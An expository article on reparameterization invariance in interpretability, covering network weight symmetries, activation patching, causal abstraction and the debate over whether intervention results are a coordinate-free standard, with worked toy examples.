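# Reparameterization invariance of causal intervention claims in interpretability

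## Changing a network's coordinates without changing what it computes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. Interpretability researchers study these activations to try to explain what trained networks do internally. They look for single units that respond to a recognisable feature of the input, and they measure angles between activation vectors. They also run interventions, in which they overwrite part of a layer's activations during a run and see how the output changes. An intervention can support a causal claim, such as that one part of a layer carries a landmark's identity and that the network's answer about the landmark's location depends on that part.

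The coordinates used to describe a network's activations are partly arbitrary. One can rewrite a layer's activations in a new coordinate system and adjust the next step of the computation to match, which leaves the network's outputs exactly the same but may change angles, lengths and the roles of individual units. A claim is reparameterization invariant if it remains true under every such rewriting. Some researchers hold that intervention results have this property and geometric measurements do not, and that intervention results are therefore the ones to trust. Others think the invariance is weaker than it looks, or that some coordinate systems deserve special treatment. The dispute depends on how the rewriting is defined and which rewritings a real network allows.

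### The definition, and a network with two units

Cut the network at one layer. Call everything up to the cut the encoder, $f_1$, and everything after it the decoder, $f_2$. For an input $x$ the activations at the cut are $h = f_1(x)$ and the output is $y = f_2(h)$. Now pick an invertible map $T$ on activation vectors. A reparameterization replaces the two halves with

$$f_1' = T \circ f_1, \qquad f_2' = f_2 \circ T^{-1},$$

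where $T \circ f_1$ means "first $f_1$, then $T$". The activations at the cut are now $T(h)$ instead of $h$, and the output is

$$f_2'(f_1'(x)) = f_2(T^{-1}(T(f_1(x)))) = f_2(f_1(x)).$$

The inverse cancels $T$ before the old decoder runs, so the two networks agree on every input, exactly. Nothing about $T$ matters except that it has an inverse. (If $T$ merged two activation vectors to which the decoder gives different outputs, no new decoder could pull them apart again.)

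The running example is a network small enough to work by hand. Its layer has two activations, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and its decoder adds them to give $y = h_1 + h_2$. Here $T$ is the shear $T(h_1, h_2) = (h_1 + h_2,\ h_2)$, whose inverse subtracts the second coordinate from the first. In the new coordinates, the decoder computes $(h_1' - h_2') + h_2' = h_1'$, so the output depends only on the first unit, whereas before the shear it depended on both.

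The shear also changes angles. The activation vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them, a standard measure of how alike two activation vectors are) is 0. The shear sends them to (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose cosine similarity is about 0.71. The output is 1 for both vectors, before and after the shear. Anyone who takes the right angle as a sign that the network keeps two quantities apart would have to explain why the angle changed when the network's behaviour did not.

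### Rewriting the analysis or rewriting the weights

People use "changing a network's coordinates" to mean two different things, and much of the later disagreement comes from confusing them.

In the first case, the change happens only in the analysis. A researcher records $h$, applies $T$, works in the new coordinates and maps back, leaving the network unchanged. Any invertible $T$ works, including nonlinear ones such as a switch to polar coordinates. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) formalizes this. It treats a network as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others, and defines a "bijective translation" of the model under any invertible map of its variables. Its example computes the logical AND of two binary inputs but stores them rotated by 20 degrees, so (1, 1) becomes roughly (1.28, 0.60). The last step un-rotates the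 pair and checks whether it sums to 2. Turning the axes back by 20 degrees gives an equally correct but much more readable version of the model, which simply copies its inputs and adds them.

The second meaning is stricter. The transformed network must have the same architecture as the original and produce the same outputs, but with different weights. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey these changes in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, where they call them functional symmetries. A functional symmetry transforms the weights without changing the output, for any input and any setting of the weights.

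The stricter kind supports an argument that the looser kind does not. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that if a quantity changes under one of the weight symmetries, it belongs to the particular weights and cannot be a fact about the function the network computes. An analyst may demand invariance under more transformations than the architecture supplies, but not under fewer. Yao, Li and Liu accept the objection that training returned one specific set of weights and that the geometry of those weights is a fact about that network. But they ask anyone who generalises from such a fact to show first that it is stable across training runs and random seeds, which they say people rarely do. That requirement seems fair, and it makes the actual symmetries worth knowing in some detail.

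### Which changes the weights can absorb

The simplest case is two linear layers in a row, $W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$. For any invertible matrix $g$, replacing $W_1$ with $gW_1$, $b_1$ with $gb_1$, and $W_2$ with $W_2 g^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged. If a linear layer produced the toy network's activations, we could apply the shear directly to that layer's weights.

Most layers put a nonlinear function between the two matrices, and this cuts the options down hard. The change of coordinates now has to pass through the nonlinearity $\sigma$: applying $g$ before it must amount to applying some invertible matrix after it. Consider a layer of ReLU units, where $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, with the output

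$$\sum_j a_j\, \sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j).$$

*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes two symmetries of this sum. One can reorder the units, since the order of terms doesn't matter. One can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive $\alpha$ and divide its outgoing weights by $\alpha$, because $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\sigma(z)$. With $\alpha = 10$, the unit's activation is ten times larger on every input, but nothing downstream changes. A ranking of ReLU units by how strongly they fire is therefore partly a ranking of arbitrary scale factors. Reordering works for any activation function applied to each unit separately in the same way, as *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) shows. Rescaling by any positive $\alpha$ works for ReLU and its relatives, but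 with tanh units one can only flip the sign of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together.

The sheared network is a valid redescription of the ReLU network, but it is not another ReLU network of the same shape. Suppose two ReLU units produce $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, and we want a single ReLU unit to produce $h_1 + h_2$. It would have to output 1 at both $x = (1, -1)$ and $x = (-1, 1)$. Since these inputs are opposites, the unit's weights must contribute nothing at either one, and its bias must be 1. But then it also outputs 1 at $x = (0, 0)$, where $h_1 + h_2 = 0$, so no single ReLU unit can compute the sum. This is one reason some researchers speak of a privileged basis, a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from others.

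A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps one vector per token, called the residual stream, and its blocks read from that vector and add to it. Inside an attention head, three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one. The head takes the weighted average of the values, and a fourth matrix writes the result back into the stream.

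The only operation between the value matrix and the output matrix is an average, which is linear. We can therefore apply any invertible matrix to the values and its inverse on the output side without changing the result. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) notes that only the product of the output and value matrices affects the result. In grouped-query attention, a common memory-saving design, several query heads share one value head, so they must also share the change of coordinates. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which presents a method for compressing models by choosing good bases, notes this restriction.

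The query–key side depends on how the model encodes position. Without any position-dependent step inside the dot product, one can multiply the queries by any invertible $\Lambda$ and the keys by $\Lambda^{-\top}$ (the inverse transpose), and every score stays the same. François and Ravera list only rotations here, but that is because they apply one and the same matrix to both sides. Many current models, however, use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which splits the head's dimensions into two-dimensional planes and rotates each plane at its own speed as the token's position increases. The score between a query $q$ and a key $k$ at relative distance $\tau$ becomes $q^\top R(\tau) k$, with the rotation $R(\tau)$ stuck in the middle. Yao and colleagues work out what is left. Multiply queries by $\Lambda$ and keys by $\Lambda'$; the scores survive only if

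$$\Lambda^\top R(\tau)\, \Lambda' = R(\tau) \quad \text{for every } \tau.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the rotation is the identity, so $\Lambda' = \Lambda^{-\top}$. Substituting this back shows that $\Lambda^{-\top}$ must commute with every $R(\tau)$. When the planes all rotate at different speeds, the only matrices that commute with every $R(\tau)$ are those that rotate and scale each plane separately. For a head with 128 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters from $128^2 = 16{,}384$ to 128.

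Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, unless the weights are degenerate, two attention layers with RoPE that compute the same function differ only in the order of their heads, an invertible map on each head's value–output path, and these stretched planar rotations on its query–key path. The theorem covers a single attention layer, and they know of no complete classification for a deep network.

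The remaining query–key freedom is small, but it can still change the angles between keys. For example, in a head with two planes, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) are perpendicular. Stretching the first plane of the keys by a factor of 3 and shrinking the first plane of the queries by the same factor leaves every attention score unchanged, but raises the cosine similarity of the two keys from 0 to 0.8. This affects KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding cached keys, because it chooses them by cosine similarity. Yao and colleagues point out that two sets of weights with identical outputs can make KeyDiff discard different tokens. They do not dispute that it works well on the models its designers tried. They propose instead to compare keys by the mean squared change in attention score when one is swapped for the other, which is the same in all the equivalent networks.

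The known way to change the residual stream's coordinates without changing the network's outputs is to rotate them. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT* for transformers that normalise with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its length (up to a constant) before a block reads it. A rotation $Q$ preserves lengths, so rotating and normalising give the same vector in either order. Multiplying the embedding matrix and every matrix that writes to the stream by $Q$, and every matrix that reads from it by $Q^\top$, therefore leaves the outputs unchanged. Every layer must use the same $Q$ because each block adds its result to what earlier blocks wrote.

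Two details of real models complicate rotation. RMSNorm usually has a learned gain for each coordinate, and a rotation mixes coordinates that have different gains. Multiplying the gains into the next weight matrix beforehand solves this without changing any output. Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. An arbitrary rotation therefore changes the output unless the subtraction is first moved into the neighbouring matrices as well. Engineers routinely make these adjustments. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate a model and then remove the least important directions, which cut up to a quarter of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks without examples in the prompt. *QuaRot*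 (2024) uses the same rotation to make four-bit arithmetic work.

Inside the feed-forward blocks, between their two matrices, a rotation meets the nonlinearity and the weights cannot fully absorb it.

Geometry determines how much a given family of transformations distorts a measurement, and Yao and colleagues have tabulated these effects. Each row below keeps everything in the rows above it.

| Transformations allowed | Quantities that stay the same |
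|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Rank and span of centred activations; whether one subspace contains another |
| Rotation or reflection with one overall scale, plus a shift | Angles and cosine similarity between directions; which activations are nearest neighbours |
| Rotation or reflection, plus a shift | Distances; the length of a vector that someone adds to the activations |

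The toy example seems less general in light of these symmetries. Its shear changes cosine similarity, and reparameterizing real weights can do the same in a head's values or keys. But in the residual stream, where much interpretability work takes place, the known weight symmetry is a rotation, which preserves cosine similarity between directions. The objection to cosine similarity applies there only under the looser meaning, which counts every invertible redescription, whether or not any weights realise it.

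Two networks that agree on every input need not, in general, have layers related by an invertible map, but a narrower result holds for the last step of language models. These models compute output probabilities from the dot products of a final vector with one vector per vocabulary token. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reviews a theorem that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, an invertible linear map relates their final vectors, and its inverse transpose relates their token vectors (measured from a reference token). The theorem requires vectors varied enough to span the whole space, a condition that is easy to meet with some 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions, as in GPT-2.

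### Patching, causal abstraction and how to score a match

The debate centres on activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. The experimenter runs the network on a source prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on a base prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites some of the activations with the saved ones. If the network now leans towards "Paris" and away from "Rome", the overwritten part had something to do with which landmark the prompt named. The choice of source determines what the experiment can show. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt as the source would instead locate where the network stores the language. Patching can't reveal anything that the two prompts have in common.

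In the toy network, let the base activations be $h = (0, 1)$, with output 1, and the source activations be $h = (2, 3)$, with output 5. Patching $h_1$ replaces the base's 0 with the source's 2, so the activations become $(2, 1)$ and the output is 3.

Researchers usually patch a network's activations to find out whether it carries out a particular algorithm. It does if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on the network match corresponding interventions on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose the base input is a pair of triangles and a pair of squares, for which the answer is True, and the source input's first pair is a triangle and a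 square. Copying the source's result for the first pair into the algorithm's run on the base flips the answer to False. For the algorithm to be an abstraction of the network, there must be some part of the network's activations that also flips the network's answer when copied from the source run into the base run. The full definition requires such a match for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating its state into the algorithm's terms must give the same result as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

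"Some part of the activations" can mean a set of new variables computed from the units, rather than a set of the units themselves. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines an alignment map as an invertible map, one for each layer, from the activations to an equal number of new variables. The researcher matches some of these with variables of the algorithm and may leave the rest unused. To intervene, the researcher applies the map, replaces the matched variables with their source values, and maps back. The shear from earlier is one such map. Its first coordinate, $h_1 + h_2$, can be matched with the variable "total" in an algorithm that computes a total and reports it. The base maps to (1, 1) and the source to (5, 3). Swapping the first coordinate gives (5, 1), which maps back to $h = (4, 1)$, and the network outputs 5, as the algorithm does under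 the same intervention. The paper's experiments compare maps of increasing power: the identity, which keeps the original units; orthogonal matrices, the kind of map that distributed alignment search (DAS) trains; and invertible neural networks.

Real networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. IIA is the same as ordinary accuracy if base and source are always the same input, but it is a harder test when they differ. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced DAS, describes a small network that solves its task perfectly but whose outputs under patching do not match the algorithm's predictions, at least for the alignment in question.

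In the toy network, one patch is not enough to identify the right alignment. Suppose the algorithm adds two variables, $A$ and $B$, whose true counterparts are $h_1$ and $h_2$. Replacing $A$ with its source value predicts $2 + 1 = 3$, and patching $h_1$ gives 3. But a researcher who wrongly matched $A$ with $h_2$ would patch $h_2$ instead, get $(0, 3)$, and also see an output of 3. A second source, $h = (2, 5)$, distinguishes the two alignments. The algorithm still predicts 3, and patching $h_1$ gives 3, but patching $h_2$ gives 5. Over these two interventions, the right alignment has an IIA of 1 and the wrong one has an IIA of one half.

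## The case that intervention results are an invariant standard

A claim about a network should not change when only the description of the network changes. Intervention results meet this standard because they are outputs, and a network's outputs do not depend on how anyone describes the layers in between. Cosine similarities and activation norms do not meet it. The argument is appealing because both of its steps assume little. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) goes further and makes requirements of this kind part of the definition of interpretability. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, have doubts about that programme but fairly state its reasoning, which is that if two internal descriptions fit the same behaviour and yield different explanations, the difference comes from the interpreter's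 choice of description.

### From whole layers to parts of layers

The proof is shortest when the patch replaces everything at the cut. Throw away the base activations and put in $h_{\text{source}}$, the activations from the source run. The decoder then outputs $f_2(h_{\text{source}})$. After a reparameterization by $T$, the source run produces $T(h_{\text{source}})$ at the cut and the decoder is $f_2' = f_2 \circ T^{-1}$, so the same patch gives

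$$f_2'(T(h_{\text{source}})) = f_2(T^{-1}(T(h_{\text{source}}))) = f_2(h_{\text{source}}).$$

This holds for every invertible $T$, linear or not. In the toy network, the source state is (2, 3) before the shear and (5, 3) after it, and the matching decoder returns 5 both times.

If everything the decoder uses passes through the layer, we learn nothing from overwriting the whole layer, because the rest of the run becomes the source run and $f_2(h_{\text{source}})$ is the network's ordinary output for the source input. The informative experiments replace one part, such as a token position, an attention head or a subspace, and keep the rest of the base run.

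Some of these inherit the proof at once. Suppose the layer holds two token vectors, $a$ and $b$, and the reparameterization treats them separately, sending $a$ to $T_a(a)$ and $b$ to $T_b(b)$. Patching all of $a$ gives

$$f_2'(T_a(a_{\text{source}}), T_b(b_{\text{base}})) = f_2(a_{\text{source}}, b_{\text{base}}),$$

by the same cancellation. The argument also covers an attention head whose averaged value vector the experimenter replaces entirely, since the freedom in a head's values mixes coordinates within that head only. A subspace inside one vector is harder, because $T$ can mix the part that the experimenter replaces with the part that stays.

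The general solution is to translate the intervention along with the coordinates. If $F$ is the network's mechanisms, the rules that compute each variable from the others, then a bijective translation $\tau$ turns them into $\tau \circ F \circ \tau^{-1}$. It also pairs every intervention on the new variables with one on the old. Fixing a new variable at some value in the old description means computing the old variables as usual, translating them, overwriting the new variable and translating back. Geiger and colleagues prove that, for any bijective $\tau$, intervening in the old description and translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and running the new description. The proof is again a string of substitutions in which $\tau$ cancels its inverse.

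The rotated AND network is a convenient check. Setting the first un-rotated variable to 0 changes (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the answer drops from 1 to 0. In the rotated description, the same intervention changes (1.28, 0.60) to (0.34, 0.94). Both numbers change, rather than just one as in the un-rotated description, but the answer is again 0.

Geiger and colleagues also point out that exact transformations compose, so if an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network under some set of interventions, it is also an exact abstraction of every bijective translation of that network under the translated interventions. This holds even when the change of coordinates doesn't preserve right angles. But the experimenter must translate the intervention too. Someone who overwrites "the first coordinate" in both descriptions has run two different experiments and has no reason to expect the same result.

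### Two precedents from 2017

The idea of testing explanations this way came from work on attributing predictions to inputs. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) studied how to divide the credit for a prediction among the input features, such as the pixels of an image. They called two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give identical attributions for any two such networks. They argued that attribution involves only inputs and outputs, so implementation details shouldn't affect it. They also argued that if an architecture has more freedom than a function needs, training can settle on either of two sets of weights for that function, depending on the initialisation, and the explanation shouldn't depend on which.

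Gradients satisfy the axiom because of the chain rule. Suppose the toy network's layer copies two inputs, $h_1 = x_1$ and $h_2 = x_2$. The derivatives of the output with respect to the layer are (1, 1) before the shear and (1, 0) after it. But the shear also changes the layer's derivatives with respect to the inputs, and multiplying the two sets of derivatives gives an input gradient of (1, 1) in both cases. Some well-known attribution methods break the axiom because they replace derivatives with finite differences layer by layer.

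Sundararajan and colleagues knew that a method can pass the test without being good. For the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, moving from $x = 0$ to $x = 2$ raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so a gradient method gives $x$ no credit. Their own method, integrated gradients, fixes this by accumulating gradients along the line from a baseline input to the actual one. Two invariant methods can also disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a method from the economics of cost sharing splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues thought the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective.

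Extending the axiom from inputs to internal states requires a way to match the hidden states of two networks. The networks share their inputs, so "the top-left pixel" means the same thing for both, but their hidden layers have no shared coordinates. The map $T$ provides the match by pairing the state $h$ in one network with $T(h)$ in the other. The internal version is therefore narrower than Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom, because it covers only networks related by a known map, while theirs covers every pair with the same outputs.

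The second precedent concerns weights. Many researchers had suspected that networks generalise better when training ends in a flat minimum, a place where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that the usual measures of flatness depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Consider a single ReLU unit with incoming weight $\theta_1$ and outgoing weight $\theta_2$, one training input of 1 and a target of 1. With positive $\theta_1$, the loss is

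$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_1\theta_2 - 1)^2,$$

and wherever $\theta_1\theta_2 = 1$ the steepest curvature (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives) is $\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2$. At $\theta = (1, 1)$ this is 2. Multiply the incoming weight by 10 and divide the outgoing one by 10, and it rises to 100.01, while the network computes exactly the same function and so generalises exactly as well.

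Dinh and colleagues prove the general version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Unless all the second derivatives at a minimum are zero, some rescaling makes the curvature there arbitrarily large. They also make the argument for reparametrization by any bijection, so their paper covers both senses of "changing coordinates". They conclude that flatness cannot explain generalisation until someone specifies the parametrization.

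The intervention argument applies the same reasoning to activations. The rescaling that sharpened the minimum also enlarges the unit's activation, but patching the unit with its source value gives the same output as it did before the rescaling.

The later history of flatness is a reason to be a little cautious about this argument, though. Dinh and colleagues acknowledged that, among the minima that standard training finds, the ones that generalise well tend to be flatter. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks and found settings where flatness provably implies generalisation and others where some of the flattest solutions fail to generalise. So a quantity that rescaling can change arbitrarily may still be informative about the networks that training actually produces, but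 anyone relying on it has to find out when it is.

### What happens to angles, norms and principal components

The toy network is enough to show that activation norms are not invariant. The vector (1, −1) has length 1.41 and (0, 1) has length 1. The shear sends them to (0, −1) and (1, 1), whose lengths are 1 and 1.41, so the vector that was longer is now shorter.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted an invertible matrix just before the final linear classifier in trained networks, multiplied the classifier's weights by the inverse, and measured how the angles between activation vectors changed. In a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, and the raw output scores moved by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error. The cosine similarity between pairs of activation vectors changed by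 0.13 on average. The lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours also changed, with an average Jaccard overlap (shared members divided by all members of either list) of 0.72. Cain reads this as 28% of neighbours changing, which is a bit high, because two lists of ten with that overlap share more than eight members.

A convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, gave a smaller average change in cosine similarity, 0.05, but about the same overlap between neighbour lists. Cain then varied how unevenly the matrix stretches the space. A rotation changed no cosine similarities, as it must. When the matrix stretched the most stretched direction twenty times as much as the least stretched, 37% of images got a different nearest neighbour. Joshi and colleagues complain that the symmetry view does not explain how a violation leads to a concrete failure. Changed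 neighbours are at least one way, since a tool that explains a prediction by retrieving the most similar examples would retrieve different examples for the same model.

The same experiments rule out a naive reading of principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. In the digits network, the variance along these directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6, a ratio of more than 2,000. Cain applied the transformation that rescales each variance to 1. A compensating inverse would again leave the outputs unchanged, but no direction now varies more than any other, so the components can no longer be ranked by variance.

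Cain used small networks and chose the matrices, so the results show how far a redescription can change the numbers, but not how far training would. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) provides some evidence on the effect of training from ten language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Picozzi ranked pairs of text passages from near to far, once by the distance between a model's output probabilities and once by the distance between its activations, then measured how well the rankings agreed across models. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for outputs and 0.62 for activations in the middle layers. Random reparameterizations that preserved the outputs steadily reduced the agreement between activation rankings, while the agreement between output rankings stayed constant to machine precision.

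That constancy follows from the set-up, since a transformation that preserves outputs cannot change a comparison of outputs. The 0.62 is more interesting because it shows the models' activation distances agreeing fairly well, although, as Picozzi stresses, nothing in the models' behaviour forces them to. Training therefore seems to favour some coordinates over others. A defender of interventions would say that this regularity needs its own explanation and evidence. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, likewise see little reason to assume Euclidean geometry in advance, and want activations to count as close when they produce similar outputs.

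### What a language model's outputs leave undetermined

A language model's output probabilities determine its final vectors only up to an invertible linear map, provided that the vectors span the space. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, conclude that Euclidean angles and orthogonality between final vectors depend on the parametrization. They extend this to every hidden layer, arguing that each block adds its result to a common residual stream. The extension is right about describing the same vectors in different coordinates, but it goes too far as a claim about the weights, because the known weight symmetry of the residual stream allows only rotations.

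The freedom is even larger when the differences between token vectors do not span the space. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) work out this case in *All or None*. If a model's final vectors have three dimensions but its token vectors differ from one another only within a plane, the part of the final vector perpendicular to that plane adds the same amount to every token's score, and the softmax cancels it. That part can vary with the text in any way, so two models with identical outputs can have final vectors that no linear map relates. A linear map still relates the parts that affect the probabilities.

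Their title refers to the result that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same output distribution or in none. For example, suppose the question "Is the text written in English?" is appended to each of many passages. If, in one model, a flat boundary separates the final vectors of passages for which the most likely next word is "yes" from those for which it is "no", then every model with the same output distribution has such a boundary.

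Interventions are not the only invariant evidence, but they are causal as well as invariant. Suppose the toy network has a third activation, $h_3$, that the decoder ignores. A linear probe, which predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations, can read $h_3$ in any linear coordinate system. Patching $h_3$ doesn't change the output in any of these systems, and only the patching result shows that the network doesn't use $h_3$.

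All these theorems assume that the two models' outputs are exactly equal, but the outputs of separately trained models never are. Nielsen and colleagues proved that near-equality is not enough. They constructed pairs of models whose output distributions are arbitrarily close in KL divergence, which ordinary training in effect minimises, but whose final vectors are far from linearly related. This can happen because KL divergence is barely affected by changes among very unlikely outputs, even when those changes require large differences in the vectors.

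A follow-up by much the same group, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, found a measure that does better. If two models' raw scores are close, their final vectors are close to a linear relation. KL divergence controls the distance between scores only weakly. If no output has a probability below $\tau$ in either model, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4 (\log \tau)^2}{\tau}\, d_{\text{KL}}.$$

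With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000, so the KL divergence is multiplied by at least 23 million. In the paper's image experiments, a small model that learned to match a larger model's scores kept more of the larger model's linearly readable concepts than one trained on KL divergence. Two language models that predict text almost equally well may therefore differ internally by much more than a change of coordinates, and the invariance proof does not cover such a pair.

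### The prompts and outputs tested

Joshi and colleagues object to claims that go further than the evidence from an intervention. They sort claims with Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates what goes together, what happens under an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence at one level does not establish claims at the next. In their example, overwriting some activations makes a model refuse harmful requests more often. This shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but it does not show that the effect will hold against new ways of tricking the model, or that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, since other pathways might also produce refusals.

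Researchers do overreach in this way, or at least write as if they did. In a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. They inferred the strength of a claim largely from its verb, so "encodes" counted as a strong causal claim. They acknowledge that some of these verbs may just be conventional in the field, so the audit is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

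The toy network shows that an invariant intervention result may not single out one direction. Its decoder adds the two activations, so adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (3, −2) to the layer raises the output by exactly 1. The three transported interventions still raise the output by 1 after any reparameterization. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same problem in real models, where infinitely many directions have equivalent effects on behaviour because the output is insensitive to so many directions in a layer. An experimenter who finds one direction that works has an invariant result about its effect, but very little evidence that the model uses that direction rather than another.

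A defender of the invariant standard can accept all of this. The statement "on this base and this source, this patch gives this output" is true in every coordinate system, and it applies only to that base and source. Cosine similarities also come from particular prompts, so the objection gives no reason to go back to them. But invariance supports a much smaller claim than people usually want to make, and the larger claims need further experiments. Joshi and colleagues recommend patching in both directions, to see whether a component can restore a behaviour and whether disrupting it removes the behaviour. For claims about a direction, they also want evidence that the direction still works on new kinds of text.

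## The case that invariance depends on the variables chosen

The relativist objection to the invariant standard starts from the fact that an experimenter has to decide what a layer's parts are before patching one of them. Transporting an intervention into new coordinates preserves its result only because the analyst carries the original parts along.

In the toy network, patching $h_1$ gave an output of 3, and so does the transported patch. But the transported patch sets the sheared network's first unit to 3, which is neither its base value, 1, nor its source value, 5. A researcher who had seen only the sheared network would patch in the source value and get an output of 5. The original patch and the researcher's patch are both correct interchange interventions on "the first unit", but they give different outputs.

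An intervention claim holds across a change of coordinates only with its alignment map specified, as in "under this map, replacing this variable changes the output in this way." The claim "this direction encodes gender" leaves out the map. A relativist can call it incomplete rather than false, just as a speed is incomplete without a reference frame.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare two small circuits for the task about pairs of shapes. The first circuit checks whether each pair matches and compares the two results. The second has one unit that checks the first pair and another that computes the final answer directly from all four shapes. No unit in the second circuit holds the second pair's result, but that pair matches exactly when the two units agree, so an invertible map turns the second circuit into the first.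 Under this map, setting the first pair's result to "different" in the first circuit is equivalent to fixing one unit in the second circuit and rewiring the other to compute whether the second pair differs. Whether the second circuit also checks each pair and compares the results depends on whether that rewiring counts as an intervention on a single variable.

### Any algorithm fits any network

If an analyst may use any invertible map, very little remains for an experiment to rule out. Sutter and colleagues prove this under five assumptions:

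- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them in a list. Text qualifies, and so do digital images of a fixed size.
- Every layer is injective: two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- Every output is reachable from every layer. Some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network choose that output outright, without a tie.
- The algorithm fits inside the network. One can assign each of its variables to a separate unit, in an order that matches the order of computation, and still have an unused unit in each layer.
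- The network solves the task, giving the right output for every input.

Under the theorem, any algorithm for the task is then a causal abstraction of the network. The theorem covers interventions that use values from actual inputs or from earlier interventions of the same kind. These are the interventions researchers run in practice.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with randomly drawn, real-valued weights is injective with probability 1. They also passed 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network and found no two with the same activations. Reachability can fail if a model's final layer is too narrow to make every word in a large vocabulary the top choice, but this seems to be rare in practice.

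The toy network illustrates how the proof works. Let its inputs be pairs of whole numbers, which the layer copies, so $h = (x_1, x_2)$ and the output is their sum. Now take an absurd algorithm for addition that checks whether $x_1$ is greater than 1 and stores the answer as $Q$. It then repeats the check and outputs the sum if the new answer agrees with $Q$, and 0 otherwise. In a normal run the two answers always agree, so the algorithm adds correctly. But if we copy $Q$ from the source (2, 3) into a run on the base (0, 1), the two answers disagree and the algorithm outputs 0.

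The toy network checks nothing, yet some alignment map makes it pass this test. One such map gives every pair of whole numbers its own serial number and sends the pair to that number written twice. If (0, 1) has the number 0.17 and (2, 3) has 0.58, the base becomes (0.17, 0.17) and the source becomes (0.58, 0.58). Either coordinate alone identifies the whole input, so we can work out $Q$ from the first one. Patching the source's first coordinate into the base gives (0.58, 0.17). No input produces this combination, so we can choose which activations it stands for. From the first coordinate we know that $Q$ should be true, and from the second that the base was (0, 1), so the algorithm's output is 0. We therefore let (0.58, 0.17) stand for the activations (0.5, −0.5), which add up to 0 and which no input produces either.

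The general proof does this for every mixed combination, one layer at a time. Because the inputs are countable, each reachable state can be given its own real number in every coordinate, and because the layers are injective, that number identifies the input. Reachability and the network's continuity together guarantee uncountably many activation vectors for each output, so an unused one is always available. When an intervention overwrites the other units in a layer, the spare unit preserves the information that later layers need.

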